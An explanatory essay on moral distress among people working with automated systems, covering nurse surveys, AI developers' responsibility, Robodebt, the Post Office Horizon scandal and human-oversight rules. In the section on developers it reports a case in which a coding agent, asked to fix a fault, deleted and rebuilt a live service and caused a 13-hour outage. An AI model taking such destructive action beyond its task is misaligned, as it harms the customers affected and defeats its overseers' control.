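Nurses with more moral distress also tended to score higher for guilt and shame (a correlation of 0.57). But the scale combines the two in one subscore, so this result cannot show whether distressed nurses felt guilty about their actions or ashamed of themselves.

The choice of cut-off matters in simpler surveys too. Palmer and colleagues asked clinicians in the US veterans' health system how much moral distress they had felt at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. Of the 321 who answered the question, 81 percent reported at least some, but only 23 percent called it intense or severe. Fewer than one in ten of those invited responded to the survey.

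Some questions may also suit one group of workers better than another. Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues note that a prominent moral injury scale for health workers includes religious or spiritual struggles, which may not work the same way in secular countries. Fradley, Sirois and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing moral injury in health care workers living in secular societies*, considered the available scales unsuitable for countries such as the United Kingdom and developed a new ten-question scale. Maffoni, Borghi and Lamiani (2026), in *Moral distress among healthcare professionals*, tested another recent scale, which avoids specific clinical scenarios, on 205 Italian health professionals. The average score was 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 6, which suggests a much milder problem than the German survey did. But the two studies measured different things in different people, so they can't show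 whether Italian staff are better off.

Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues analysed the references cited by 2,765 publications to map research on moral injury. They found no agreed definition of the term, and papers about measurement were unusually prominent. In their interpretation, questionnaires have shaped the concept at least as much as theory has. A researcher who picks a military scale for hospital staff may therefore also be adopting a military idea of moral injury.

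### Evidence from people who work with AI

Studies that measure moral distress or moral injury in people who work with AI are hard to find. The most relevant is *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. In early 2025, the hospital was introducing software that scored patients' risk of deteriorating, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for their notes.

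The researchers adapted a moral distress questionnaire to include pressure from software. One item asked whether nurses felt pressured to follow a system's recommendation that conflicted with their clinical judgement. They also measured alert fatigue, the numbness that comes from repeated warnings, and asked nurses how likely they were to override AI alerts in various scenarios.

Nurses with more moral distress were more inclined to override the alerts, after adjustment for fatigue, workload and other factors. The association was modest. Nurses whose distress was one standard deviation higher scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on intention to override. Moral distress also statistically accounted for about a third of the link between alert fatigue and that intention. This part of the link was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up in their teams.

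If distress usually made people passive, the more distressed nurses should have planned to override less. Perhaps passivity comes later, or people say they would object and then don't. Overriding an alert is also different from speaking up. In one scenario, a nurse could dismiss a warning and carry on with their own plan without telling anyone. Ignoring the software might be a way of withdrawing from it.

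The survey has serious limits as evidence about AI. Only 47 of the nurses had been trained on any of the tools, and the hospital had no usable records of how many alerts each nurse saw. The distress questionnaire also covered other pressures, so a high score could have had little to do with software. Like Mai and Palmer, Clej and colleagues surveyed people only once, so none of these studies can show whether distress came before or after the behaviour.

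AI might even relieve some distress. *When distress meets technology* (2026), a survey of critical care nurses, found that those with more moral distress reported less moral integrity, and suggests that integrating AI into their work may weaken this association. This is plausible where software takes over tasks that kept nurses from their patients, but an association in a survey cannot establish that AI has this effect.

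*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) extends Shay's idea of moral injury to data annotators, content moderators and junior operators who keep correcting an AI system's failures but have no authority to fix their cause. The paper argues for this extension but does not measure whether these workers are morally injured.

The claim that constraint can lead professionals to resign is therefore an inference when applied to AI, based mostly on research on nurses, doctors and soldiers. The findings on institutional constraint probably transfer best, since a nurse who cannot refuse an algorithm's recommendation is in much the same position as one who cannot refuse an order. Military research on killing is a weaker guide to the experience of a doctor who meant to help and learned of the mistake only later.

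### Harms too large to imagine

Williams's driver killed one child and was there when it happened. The philosopher Günther Anders was concerned with harms so large or distant that people may feel too little about them. In 1956 he described a "Promethean gap", a growing gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine, understand or experience. People can build a bomb that kills a hundred thousand others, but they cannot picture or mourn that many deaths.

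Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, applies this idea to organisations. In one of his examples, a bank officer decides on a loan using a score based on hundreds of variables, and none of the people who contribute to the decision understands all of it. The officer and the branch manager cannot fully explain the score. The data scientists understand the model's design but not every prediction, and the executives approved the system without fully understanding how it works.

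Heilbrunn distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability, which requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. He argues that organisations are becoming more auditable but less accountable. A bank can record every version of its model and every approval, and still have no one who can tell a rejected applicant why the decision was right.

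He supports this with invented examples instead of data. Records also do not always make it harder to tell who is responsible. A permanent record of an AI's finding can make it easier to blame the radiologist who dismissed it, so better records could increase the blame on one person without helping that person explain the decision.

If Anders is right, people's feelings of responsibility may depend more on how close they are to a harm than on how much control they had. The sepsis doctor, who could not have known that the dose was wrong, watches the patient die, while the engineers who could have changed the software may never hear about the death. People who had little power to prevent a harm could then feel more shame and distress than those who had more.

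### AI developers and safety staff

Developers have more control over an AI system than its users do, but not complete control. They can test a model and change its training, but they may not be able to explain each of its outputs, and managers may decide when to release it. *Excuses, excuses* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2025) argues that developers are central to the AI business but marginal as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable.

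Devdiscourse's *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame* summarises the four excuses discussed in a paper on how developers explain their own responsibility, and the paper's replies to them. The paper draws on earlier studies and the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people contribute to an outcome.

| Excuse | What the developer claims | The reply |
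|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | "I'm responsible only for the intended use" | A developer who can foresee misuse should at least try to prevent it |
| Ignorance | "Nobody can predict how people will use it" | Developers select and refine the data, so they are best placed to anticipate misuse |
| Compulsion | "My employer told me to" | Developers often have discretion over settings and performance thresholds |
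| Inevitability | "Some harm always comes with progress" | Expecting harm is a reason to reduce it |

Ignorance and compulsion can be valid excuses because moral responsibility requires knowledge and control. The sepsis doctor could fairly plead ignorance. Whether a developer can do the same depends on what they could have found out or changed before the release. A junior engineer with a week to test someone else's model has a better case than the person who set the deadline.

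In the same studies, some developers had strong ethical convictions, while others admitted they had never seriously considered their code's effect on society. Some wanted to discuss ethical problems but had few trusted colleagues to turn to. According to Devdiscourse, some described ethical fatigue because managers would ignore any concerns they raised, and some had deliberately written poor code when asked to build something they considered unethical.

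Ethical fatigue seems closer to moral distress or learned passivity than to shame, since these developers thought they knew what was right and expected no one to listen. It may also overlap with burnout, but interview comments about being tired of objecting do not measure any of these conditions. Not all developers see accountability as a personal matter. In *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), based on interviews with 17 AI developers, those who judged actions by their consequences typically regarded accountability as a mechanism for quality assurance. A developer with that view may respond to a harmful release by improving the tests and feel little self-reproach.

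Developers can also be in the user's position when they work with AI agents. Medsker and Virmani describe a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was meant to fix a fault in a service that tracks customers' costs. Kiro instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have stepped in quickly enough. Both points can be true, because someone could have limited the permissions beforehand even if nobody could have stopped the agent in time. Whether the engineer should feel guilty depends on who was responsible for setting those permissions.

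Two people who left leading AI companies in 2026 made their reasons public. One was Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes the post in which he announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

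According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. This was a senior colleague's reply rather than a company statement. It shows that two people can both consider the risk grave and still decide differently about whether to stay.

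David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, where he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He repeated in an NPR interview that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

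These statements criticise how companies behave rather than confess guilt or shame. People also resign out of anger, fear or principle. Coxon was warning mainly about a catastrophe that has not happened, so his position differs from that of Williams's driver, who has already caused a death. Someone in Coxon's position could still feel guilty about adding to the risk, but only their own account could show that guilt.

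## Two cases: Robodebt staff and Post Office branch managers

Staff of Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments agency, have described in detail what it was like to carry out a computer's wrong decisions. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used a scheme called Robodebt to demand money from people it claimed to have overpaid, many of whom owed nothing. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, heard from staff in 2022 and 2023.

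Unlike Centrelink staff, who imposed a system's mistakes on other people, sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run branches of the British Post Office, took the blame for a system's mistakes themselves, often in a criminal court.

### How income averaging created debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office only a total for a longer period. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Robodebt asked people to explain any difference between an employer's total and what they had declared. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the total, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as their real income.

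Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$13,000 in all, and then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The worker correctly declares no income while on benefits. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and the system divides it by the 26 fortnights in the year.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
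| Income after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |

To keep the sums simple, suppose also that people can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Although the worker owes nothing, the system will calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$2,600. The department could add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$2,860.

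Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year. Averaging would also have done no harm in this example if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because the system would have spread the A$13,000 over only the fortnights worked. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online version of the scheme. In 2020, the government announced refunds that came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people.

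### What compliance officers could see, change and refuse

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of figures only prompted an investigation. Compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious files, about 20,000 a year. They looked for an explanation in the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to prove the system wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

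The department wanted people to do this online, so it left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told officers to direct people to the website. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. Even with full authority to check every debt, officers would not have had time.

Many officers understood the flaw, since averaging is simple arithmetic. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, could see evidence in some cases that no debt existed, and in early 2016 she complained that the process required staff to ignore it.

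Other staff could see less. Luke Baker was an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, so he dealt with decisions that had already gone through the system. In Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, he says that the debt team used to explain each debt, but that these explanations were missing under Robodebt. Nobody trained staff to review averaged debts either. Baker therefore had an inspection deficit for particular debts, although he could tell that the scheme's premise made no sense.

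Staff could sometimes get a debt corrected if the person produced proof. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, quotes an anonymous former employee who claimed to have seen an A$10,000 debt cancelled in about 55 minutes while a client who had threatened suicide stayed on the phone. If this is true, somebody in the department could cancel a debt quickly when they wanted to.

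Frontline staff could not refuse to use averaging, however. Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, alleges that she objected to it in about mid-2016 and that her team leader told her she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). Blake could stop doing the work, but she could not do it the way she thought was right, and someone else would presumably have taken over her cases.

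### Early objections and orders to carry on

Officials objected to averaging before the scheme existed. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes a November 2014 email from David Mason, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Mason called the proposal flawed because the law required staff to assess income fortnight by fortnight. The department's lawyers raised the same problem. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and by falsely saying that the method of assessing income would not change.

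When frontline staff began to complain, they were therefore repeating something that several senior officials already knew.

A former compliance officer who testified under the name Craig Simpson worked on an early, manual version of the scheme from May to December 2015. According to *Robodebt royal commission*, a news report of the hearing, he and his colleagues soon noticed cases where the calculation rested on invalid assumptions. Managers replied that questioning policy was not their role. An office spreadsheet ranked officers by how many calls they made and debts they raised. Managers told staff whether they were meeting their targets, but not what the targets were.

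Under such a ranking, an officer who spends an afternoon establishing that somebody owes nothing has raised no debts, while a colleague who accepts the averages may have raised several. This gives even an officer who distrusts the system and isn't afraid to say so a reason to stop checking. The ranking is known mainly from Simpson's testimony, but Blake similarly told the commission that her instructions were to get the job done with no care for accuracy.

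Taylor took her concerns to her supervisor and a compliance help desk in early 2016, and then to her director and assistant director. She wrote that staff had to "collude" in raising debts that should not exist, and added, "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act."

Tenille Collins, a director in the department, testified that in December 2016 she switched off automatic debt-raising for people who had not answered their letters, partly because of media pressure and partly because of her own misgivings. She said that her superior, Malisa Golightly, screamed at her for about an hour after finding out, and had threatened her job many times. Golightly died in 2021, so the commission could not hear her side. Collins believed the system went back to averaging some months later. According to AAP, a later conduct inquiry found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, had caused averaging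 to resume when she should have known the debts could be inaccurate.

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts. Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The royal commission found this false, according to a summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Taylor knew it was false when she read it, but assumed that Campbell didn't. She wrote back to warn Campbell that others were misleading her. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change. The commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with her concerns.

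Taylor's persistence is easier to understand if she thought the problem was her superiors' ignorance. An official who believes this has good reason to keep explaining. Once the official concludes that her superiors understand and intend to continue, explaining further is pointless, and giving up is a reasonable response to the evidence and need not be a sign of helplessness.

Baker said that each time he and his colleagues raised concerns, senior figures told them the system was working as intended. A customer service worker with more than 20 years at Centrelink, whom the commission called Ms Smith, passed on the worries of several distressed customers. The department formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving people with debt problems. Taren Preston, a social worker, says in Bannister's *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts* that "so sad, too bad" was a mantra among senior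 officers when she described people's distress. Her caseload doubled, and she saw more distressed colleagues.

### Silence, illness and departure

An anonymous submission that Johnson collected seems to describe learned passivity. The writer had spent day after day talking to people about their debts and was "so burnt out" that they gave up. "I stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong," they wrote. They drank at lunch, often called in sick and took smoking breaks to avoid the work.

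This person could still recognise a wrong decision, which rules out both overconfidence and lost skill. But the writer blames exhaustion at least as much as futility in the submission, so they may have needed rest more than proof that objecting could work.

The same submission contains some of the clearest evidence of shame. The writer was so ashamed of the work that they let customers abuse them. They were still judging themselves after the work had ended, and wrote, "To this day I think I deserved it."

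Another writer had loved working at Centrelink but left because of Robodebt. Before the scheme, this person had not minded customers' anger much, because they knew they were doing their duty. Under Robodebt, they thought the anger was justified. They knew the decision came from far above their rank but still wrote, "I was the one actively hurting people."

This is close to the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver, except that the driver could not have known what was about to happen, while the Centrelink worker knew, could leave, and eventually did. It is also moral distress in Jameton's sense, because the worker had judged what was right but could not do it in that job.

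Some staff became ill. One told the commission that they had listened to several suicide attempts over the phone and had since been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, Shorten read parliament a statement from a worker who said, "I feel responsible for the deaths of others." Blake described a colleague who eventually quit after a customer's suicide, according to SBS's *Centrelink worker gives passionate speech at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

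Part of the harm to staff may have come from what they heard, regardless of how much control they had over the debts. Hearing a suicide attempt could traumatise anyone, including an emergency call handler who had done nothing to cause it. But a call handler can usually try to help, while Centrelink workers spoke for the organisation that had sent the debt notice and often had no authority to withdraw it.

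Simpson left after about six months because the work conflicted with his values. Another anonymous employee claimed that the department had harassed and then dismissed them because they raised problems, including in a formal internal disclosure. In a December 2022 opinion piece, *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* (Department of Social Services), the responsible minister reported that the union official Lisa Newman had told the commission of high staff turnover, frequent absence and low morale. The piece gives no figures, so it can't show how much stress Robodebt added to an often stressful job.

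### Blake's lawsuit

Blake has since sued the Commonwealth, Australia's federal government, in the Federal Court over how managers treated her, Neilson reported in July 2026. Blake alleges that before she testified, a director warned her she could lose her job if she was not telling the truth. After she testified, she says, managers checked more of her work than usual. When she asked a team leader about it, she says, he told her he didn't know why and had only been told to do it. She stopped working at the agency in May 2023. She is seeking lost wages and damages for hurt, stress and humiliation.

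The Commonwealth denies receiving any concerns from Blake about the lawfulness of Robodebt or the agency's other processes. The dispute may partly be about what counts as such a concern. Blake says that in 2016 she told the agency it was wrong to average casual workers' incomes when staff knew their pay varied. A manager could have heard this as a complaint about accuracy or fairness and never recorded it as a legal warning. The court had not yet ruled on either side's claims when Neilson reported them.

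### Who gave evidence

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme received 1,099 submissions from welfare recipients, organisations and staff, according to its *Submissions* page. It did not survey a random sample of employees. Staff who had suffered or objected had more reason to come forward than those who had found the work bearable, or who had believed in the scheme and were now embarrassed. The commission said it did not assume that the staff evidence reflected everyone's experience.

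Most witnesses also gave their accounts after the government had accepted that averaging was unlawful, when it was easier to remember having doubts than to admit having had none. Taylor's emails are stronger evidence because she wrote them at the time. The anonymous submissions are weaker because nobody can question the people who wrote them, though fear of reprisals would be an understandable reason to withhold their names. Shorten was a minister attacking his political opponents when he read out the workers' statements, and he probably chose the most powerful ones.

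The testimony can therefore show that these reactions occurred, but not how common they were, because the hearings would look much the same even if a thousand other officers had processed averaged debts without concern.

Evidence about managers also comes from the conduct inquiry described by AAP, which concluded that intimidating senior leaders had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise issues. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 current and former officials, including agency heads, breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It also acknowledges that some people had tried to do the right thing.

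Robodebt only partly fits Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone. Frontline staff absorbed the public's anger over the phone and at the counter, but the official inquiries eventually blamed people who had designed, run or defended the scheme.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

Around 2000, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

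The standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error" or by their assistants. But the Post Office demanded that they make up shortfalls without first establishing what had caused them. Some used their savings or borrowed from relatives to pay.

A shortfall could be real, for example because an assistant had stolen cash or the sub-postmaster had given a customer too much. Horizon could also produce a shortfall when no money was missing. Sub-postmasters could see the total but not the underlying data or the software's known faults, so they often could not tell which had happened. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, has described phoning the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and watching it double as she followed the instructions.

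Sub-postmasters also found it hard to refuse the figures. To begin a new accounting period, they had to pay the shortfall, accept it as a debt or declare that the accounts balanced. Those who made a false declaration so they could open the next morning risked prosecution for false accounting. Many say the helpline told them nobody else was having problems. They could see only their own branch's accounts, so they could not easily discover that this was untrue.

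Prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and from 2000 courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants therefore needed evidence of faults in a system they could not examine, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the relevant records. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon.

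In December 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In 2024, an act of the UK Parliament quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own law.

In July 2025, a public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, on the scandal's human impact and compensation. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and that at least 59 had contemplated suicide, of whom 10 had attempted it. It left the question of blame to a later volume. By July, the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation, but thousands of claims were still unresolved. Earlier that year, Richard Moorhead, a law professor who sits on the board that advises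 the government on compensation, had told the University of Amsterdam that Britain was "nowhere near a solution".

For *The Post Office Scandal in the United Kingdom*, Growns, Kukucka and colleagues surveyed about 100 people who had been wrongly accused or convicted. About two-thirds reported clinically significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and about 60 percent reported clinically significant symptoms of depression. These participants were also volunteers, and people who were still suffering may have been more willing to take part, or too unwell to do so.

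The survey measures the condition of people who had lost their livelihoods, their reputations or their freedom. An innocent person convicted on a witness's lies might feel much the same. The survey is therefore strong evidence that false accusations do lasting harm, but weak evidence about how working with a system they don't control affects people.

### The four effects in each case

The table compares the people who worked directly with each system, leaving out their managers.

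| Effect | Centrelink staff | Sub-postmasters |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in the system | Not among those who testified, who distrusted the debts | Not shown; some doubted themselves, but many suspected the software |
| Learned passivity | Described in one submission, along with burnout | Not shown; many paid because they feared losing the branch or being prosecuted |
| Legitimising use | Not shown | Not shown |
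| Shame or moral distress | Both | Shame at the accusation, but not moral distress over harming others |

The first and third effects appear more clearly among senior people. Moorhead says that the Post Office's managers assumed Horizon worked and ignored its problems, partly because they didn't understand them. These managers were overconfident, and they had far more power to investigate than the sub-postmasters did.

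Robodebt's senior officials are harder to classify, because what they told staff is poor evidence of what they believed. They said that the system was working as intended, but the royal commission found that several of them knew of legal advice against averaging. They also had a motive to defend the results, because the government had committed itself to large savings before anyone had properly tested the scheme.

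In 2017, the Department of Social Services obtained new legal advice that supported averaging, and the commission's overview calls this advice "cover". Using the advice this way resembles legitimising use, in which people cite a system's output to defend a decision, except that here officials cited a lawyer's opinion to defend the system.

The shame also had different causes. Centrelink staff who felt ashamed had taken part in a real harm, however little choice they had. Sub-postmasters had usually done nothing wrong, and felt ashamed because neighbours and customers believed they were thieves. If they had a moral injury, it was closer to the kind Shay described, in which a trusted authority betrays what is right.

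### Whether opacity or lack of authority did the damage

Neither system used machine learning. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper, and Horizon was conventional accounting software. Their effects on staff therefore can't be due to the difficulty of explaining what a neural network has done.

Secrecy can hide how ordinary software works just as well as complexity can, so a sub-postmaster could still be completely unable to see inside Horizon. This opacity caused much of the harm. With full transaction records and a list of known faults, some sub-postmasters could have shown where a shortfall came from, and a defence lawyer could have challenged the presumption that the computer was right. Opacity also took away what authority sub-postmasters had, because they were entitled to dispute a debt but had little evidence to use without the data.

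Better information might not have been enough, because the Post Office could have kept demanding payment from people who knew the software was wrong. But convicting them would have been much harder.

More transparency at Centrelink would have helped reviewers such as Baker, and welfare recipients, who could not tell how the department had calculated their debts. It would have done little for Taylor or Blake, who knew what was wrong and said so, but lacked the authority to act on it. Understanding the system may even have made their work more distressing, because an officer who believed the debts were real could have ended an angry call with a clear conscience.

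Workload and management are also plausible causes. Managers who punished complaints and ranked staff by debts raised could have produced silence and shame in a paper-based system too. Automation's contribution was probably scale, since the department could not have sent 20,000 notices a week if an officer had to check each file.

Authority over individual cases would not have stopped the scheme either. From 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but continued to average other people's income.

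The government stopped using averaged income as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after two people had sued it in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. Mason had made essentially the same point in an email five years earlier.

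## What restores judgement, and whether to keep the human at all

Baker needed to see how Robodebt had calculated a debt, while Taylor needed superiors who would act on what she told them, so a remedy has to provide what the particular professional lacks.

### Helping people notice errors

One remedy for an inspection deficit is to tell people how often the system is wrong. If a tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, an officer with 60 cases should expect about six errors, but the error rate does not identify them. In the follow-up trial with ChatGPT-5.1, physicians saw the accuracy figure together with the traffic-light ratings, so the trial cannot show whether the figure helped. The ratings seem more likely to have improved the physicians' scores, because they pointed to particular recommendations.

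Explanations have a poor record of helping people judge individual outputs. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions. In some, explanations made people trust even wrong recommendations more. Lai and Tan found this effect even with explanations that had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors when the model was transparent, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them.

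In a judgement-first procedure, people record their own answer before they see the system's, so the output cannot influence their first reading of the evidence. Green cites two studies in which prompts of this kind improved people's work with algorithms. But people can still defer to the system after seeing its answer, as some physicians in the dermatology experiment did.

An auditor could also use the record of the first answer to see whether a fraud flag changed an officer's mind or only supported what the officer already believed. The record may protect the professional too, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. But it could count against a doctor who wrote down the right diagnosis and then switched to the software's wrong one. The procedure also takes time, and hurried staff may enter a careless first answer because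 they know they can change it.

### Making refusal realistic

People with the authority to refuse an output also need time to decide whether they should. Langer and colleagues list time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight, but trials that vary only the time allowed for checking are hard to find.

Suppose an agency sends 20,000 notices a week, as Robodebt did, and a proper check takes half an hour. Checking them all would take 10,000 hours a week, or about 270 full-time officers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewing every decision becomes rubber-stamping at high volume, and recommends reserving individual review for high-value decisions and vulnerable people. If those made up 5 percent of the notices, 14 officers could check them properly. The agency would still need to monitor the rest, but a small sample would have exposed a fault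 as basic as Robodebt's income averaging.

Employers can also stop punishing overrides, but in the override model, that change alone can lead officers to override too readily. If an officer faces a penalty of 10 for following a wrong output and none for overriding a right one, the threshold for overriding falls to zero, so an officer who wants only to avoid blame will override at the slightest doubt. Requiring a written explanation for each override, with the effort counted as 2 points, raises the threshold to 20 percent. It may be better to protect any decision that the officer can reasonably explain, whether it follows the output or not.

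According to Green, several regulatory guidance documents say that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. This gives staff a reason to override more often, but does not help them choose the right cases. Green cites experiments in which people's overrides tended to make decisions worse.

Staff who cannot reject an output themselves need a way to reach someone who can. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff during the design and introduction of new programs (recommendation 13.1). It also called for better feedback processes, in which managers review and respond to what staff tell them (13.2), and recommended that senior executives spend some time in frontline roles.

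These measures would help most where managers do not know about a problem. Taylor's warnings reached the head of her department and changed nothing, so a feedback channel also needs someone outside the chain of command who can act on a complaint.

### Stopping a system and moving the liability

Collins switched off automatic debt-raising at Centrelink, but the department later resumed averaging. The power to halt a system is of little use if managers with savings targets can restart it. The royal commission asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and recommended making the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The recommendation does not mention giving this body the power to stop a system.

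Incident reporting can help people who see only a small part of a problem. A shared register of faults, open to everyone who used Horizon, would have shown sub-postmasters much sooner that other branches had unexplained shortfalls too.

Software that acts by itself leaves people even less time to step in. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that users of AI agents can intervene meaningfully only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small errors grow. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight with users.

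Moving legal liability to those companies could also relieve professionals, but the effect depends on which penalties the companies take over. For example, a doctor who faces a penalty of 10 for either mistake has a threshold of 50 percent. If the developer takes over 80 percent of both penalties, the threshold stays the same and the doctor has much less to fear. If the developer takes over 80 percent only when the doctor followed the software's advice, F falls to 2 while O stays at 10, and the threshold rises to 83 percent. A reform meant to protect doctors could then make them more reluctant to reject bad advice.

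### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers, who develop them, and deployers, who use them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what a provider's design must allow overseers to do, and its *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The two articles address all three deficits.

| Deficit | Article 14: overseers must be able to | Article 26: deployers must |
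|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Refusal | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Give overseers the necessary authority and support |
| Stopping | Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Suspend a system they have reason to think poses a risk, and report serious incidents |

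The duties in Article 14 apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so their extent is open to dispute. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or expressly protects an overseer from punishment for an override, although "necessary support" could include both. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

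The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently misses 20 percent of false matches, 4 percent will get past both, but the second check will add much less if the same faces tend to fool both people.

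None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

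### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. For example, the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI.

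Green begins with evidence that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. Even if the check does not work, requiring it reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. When the system causes harm, the agency's leaders and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

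Green's examples show how agencies can benefit from an algorithm while shifting responsibility for its decisions to the people who use it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised concerns. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green accepts that the officers could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

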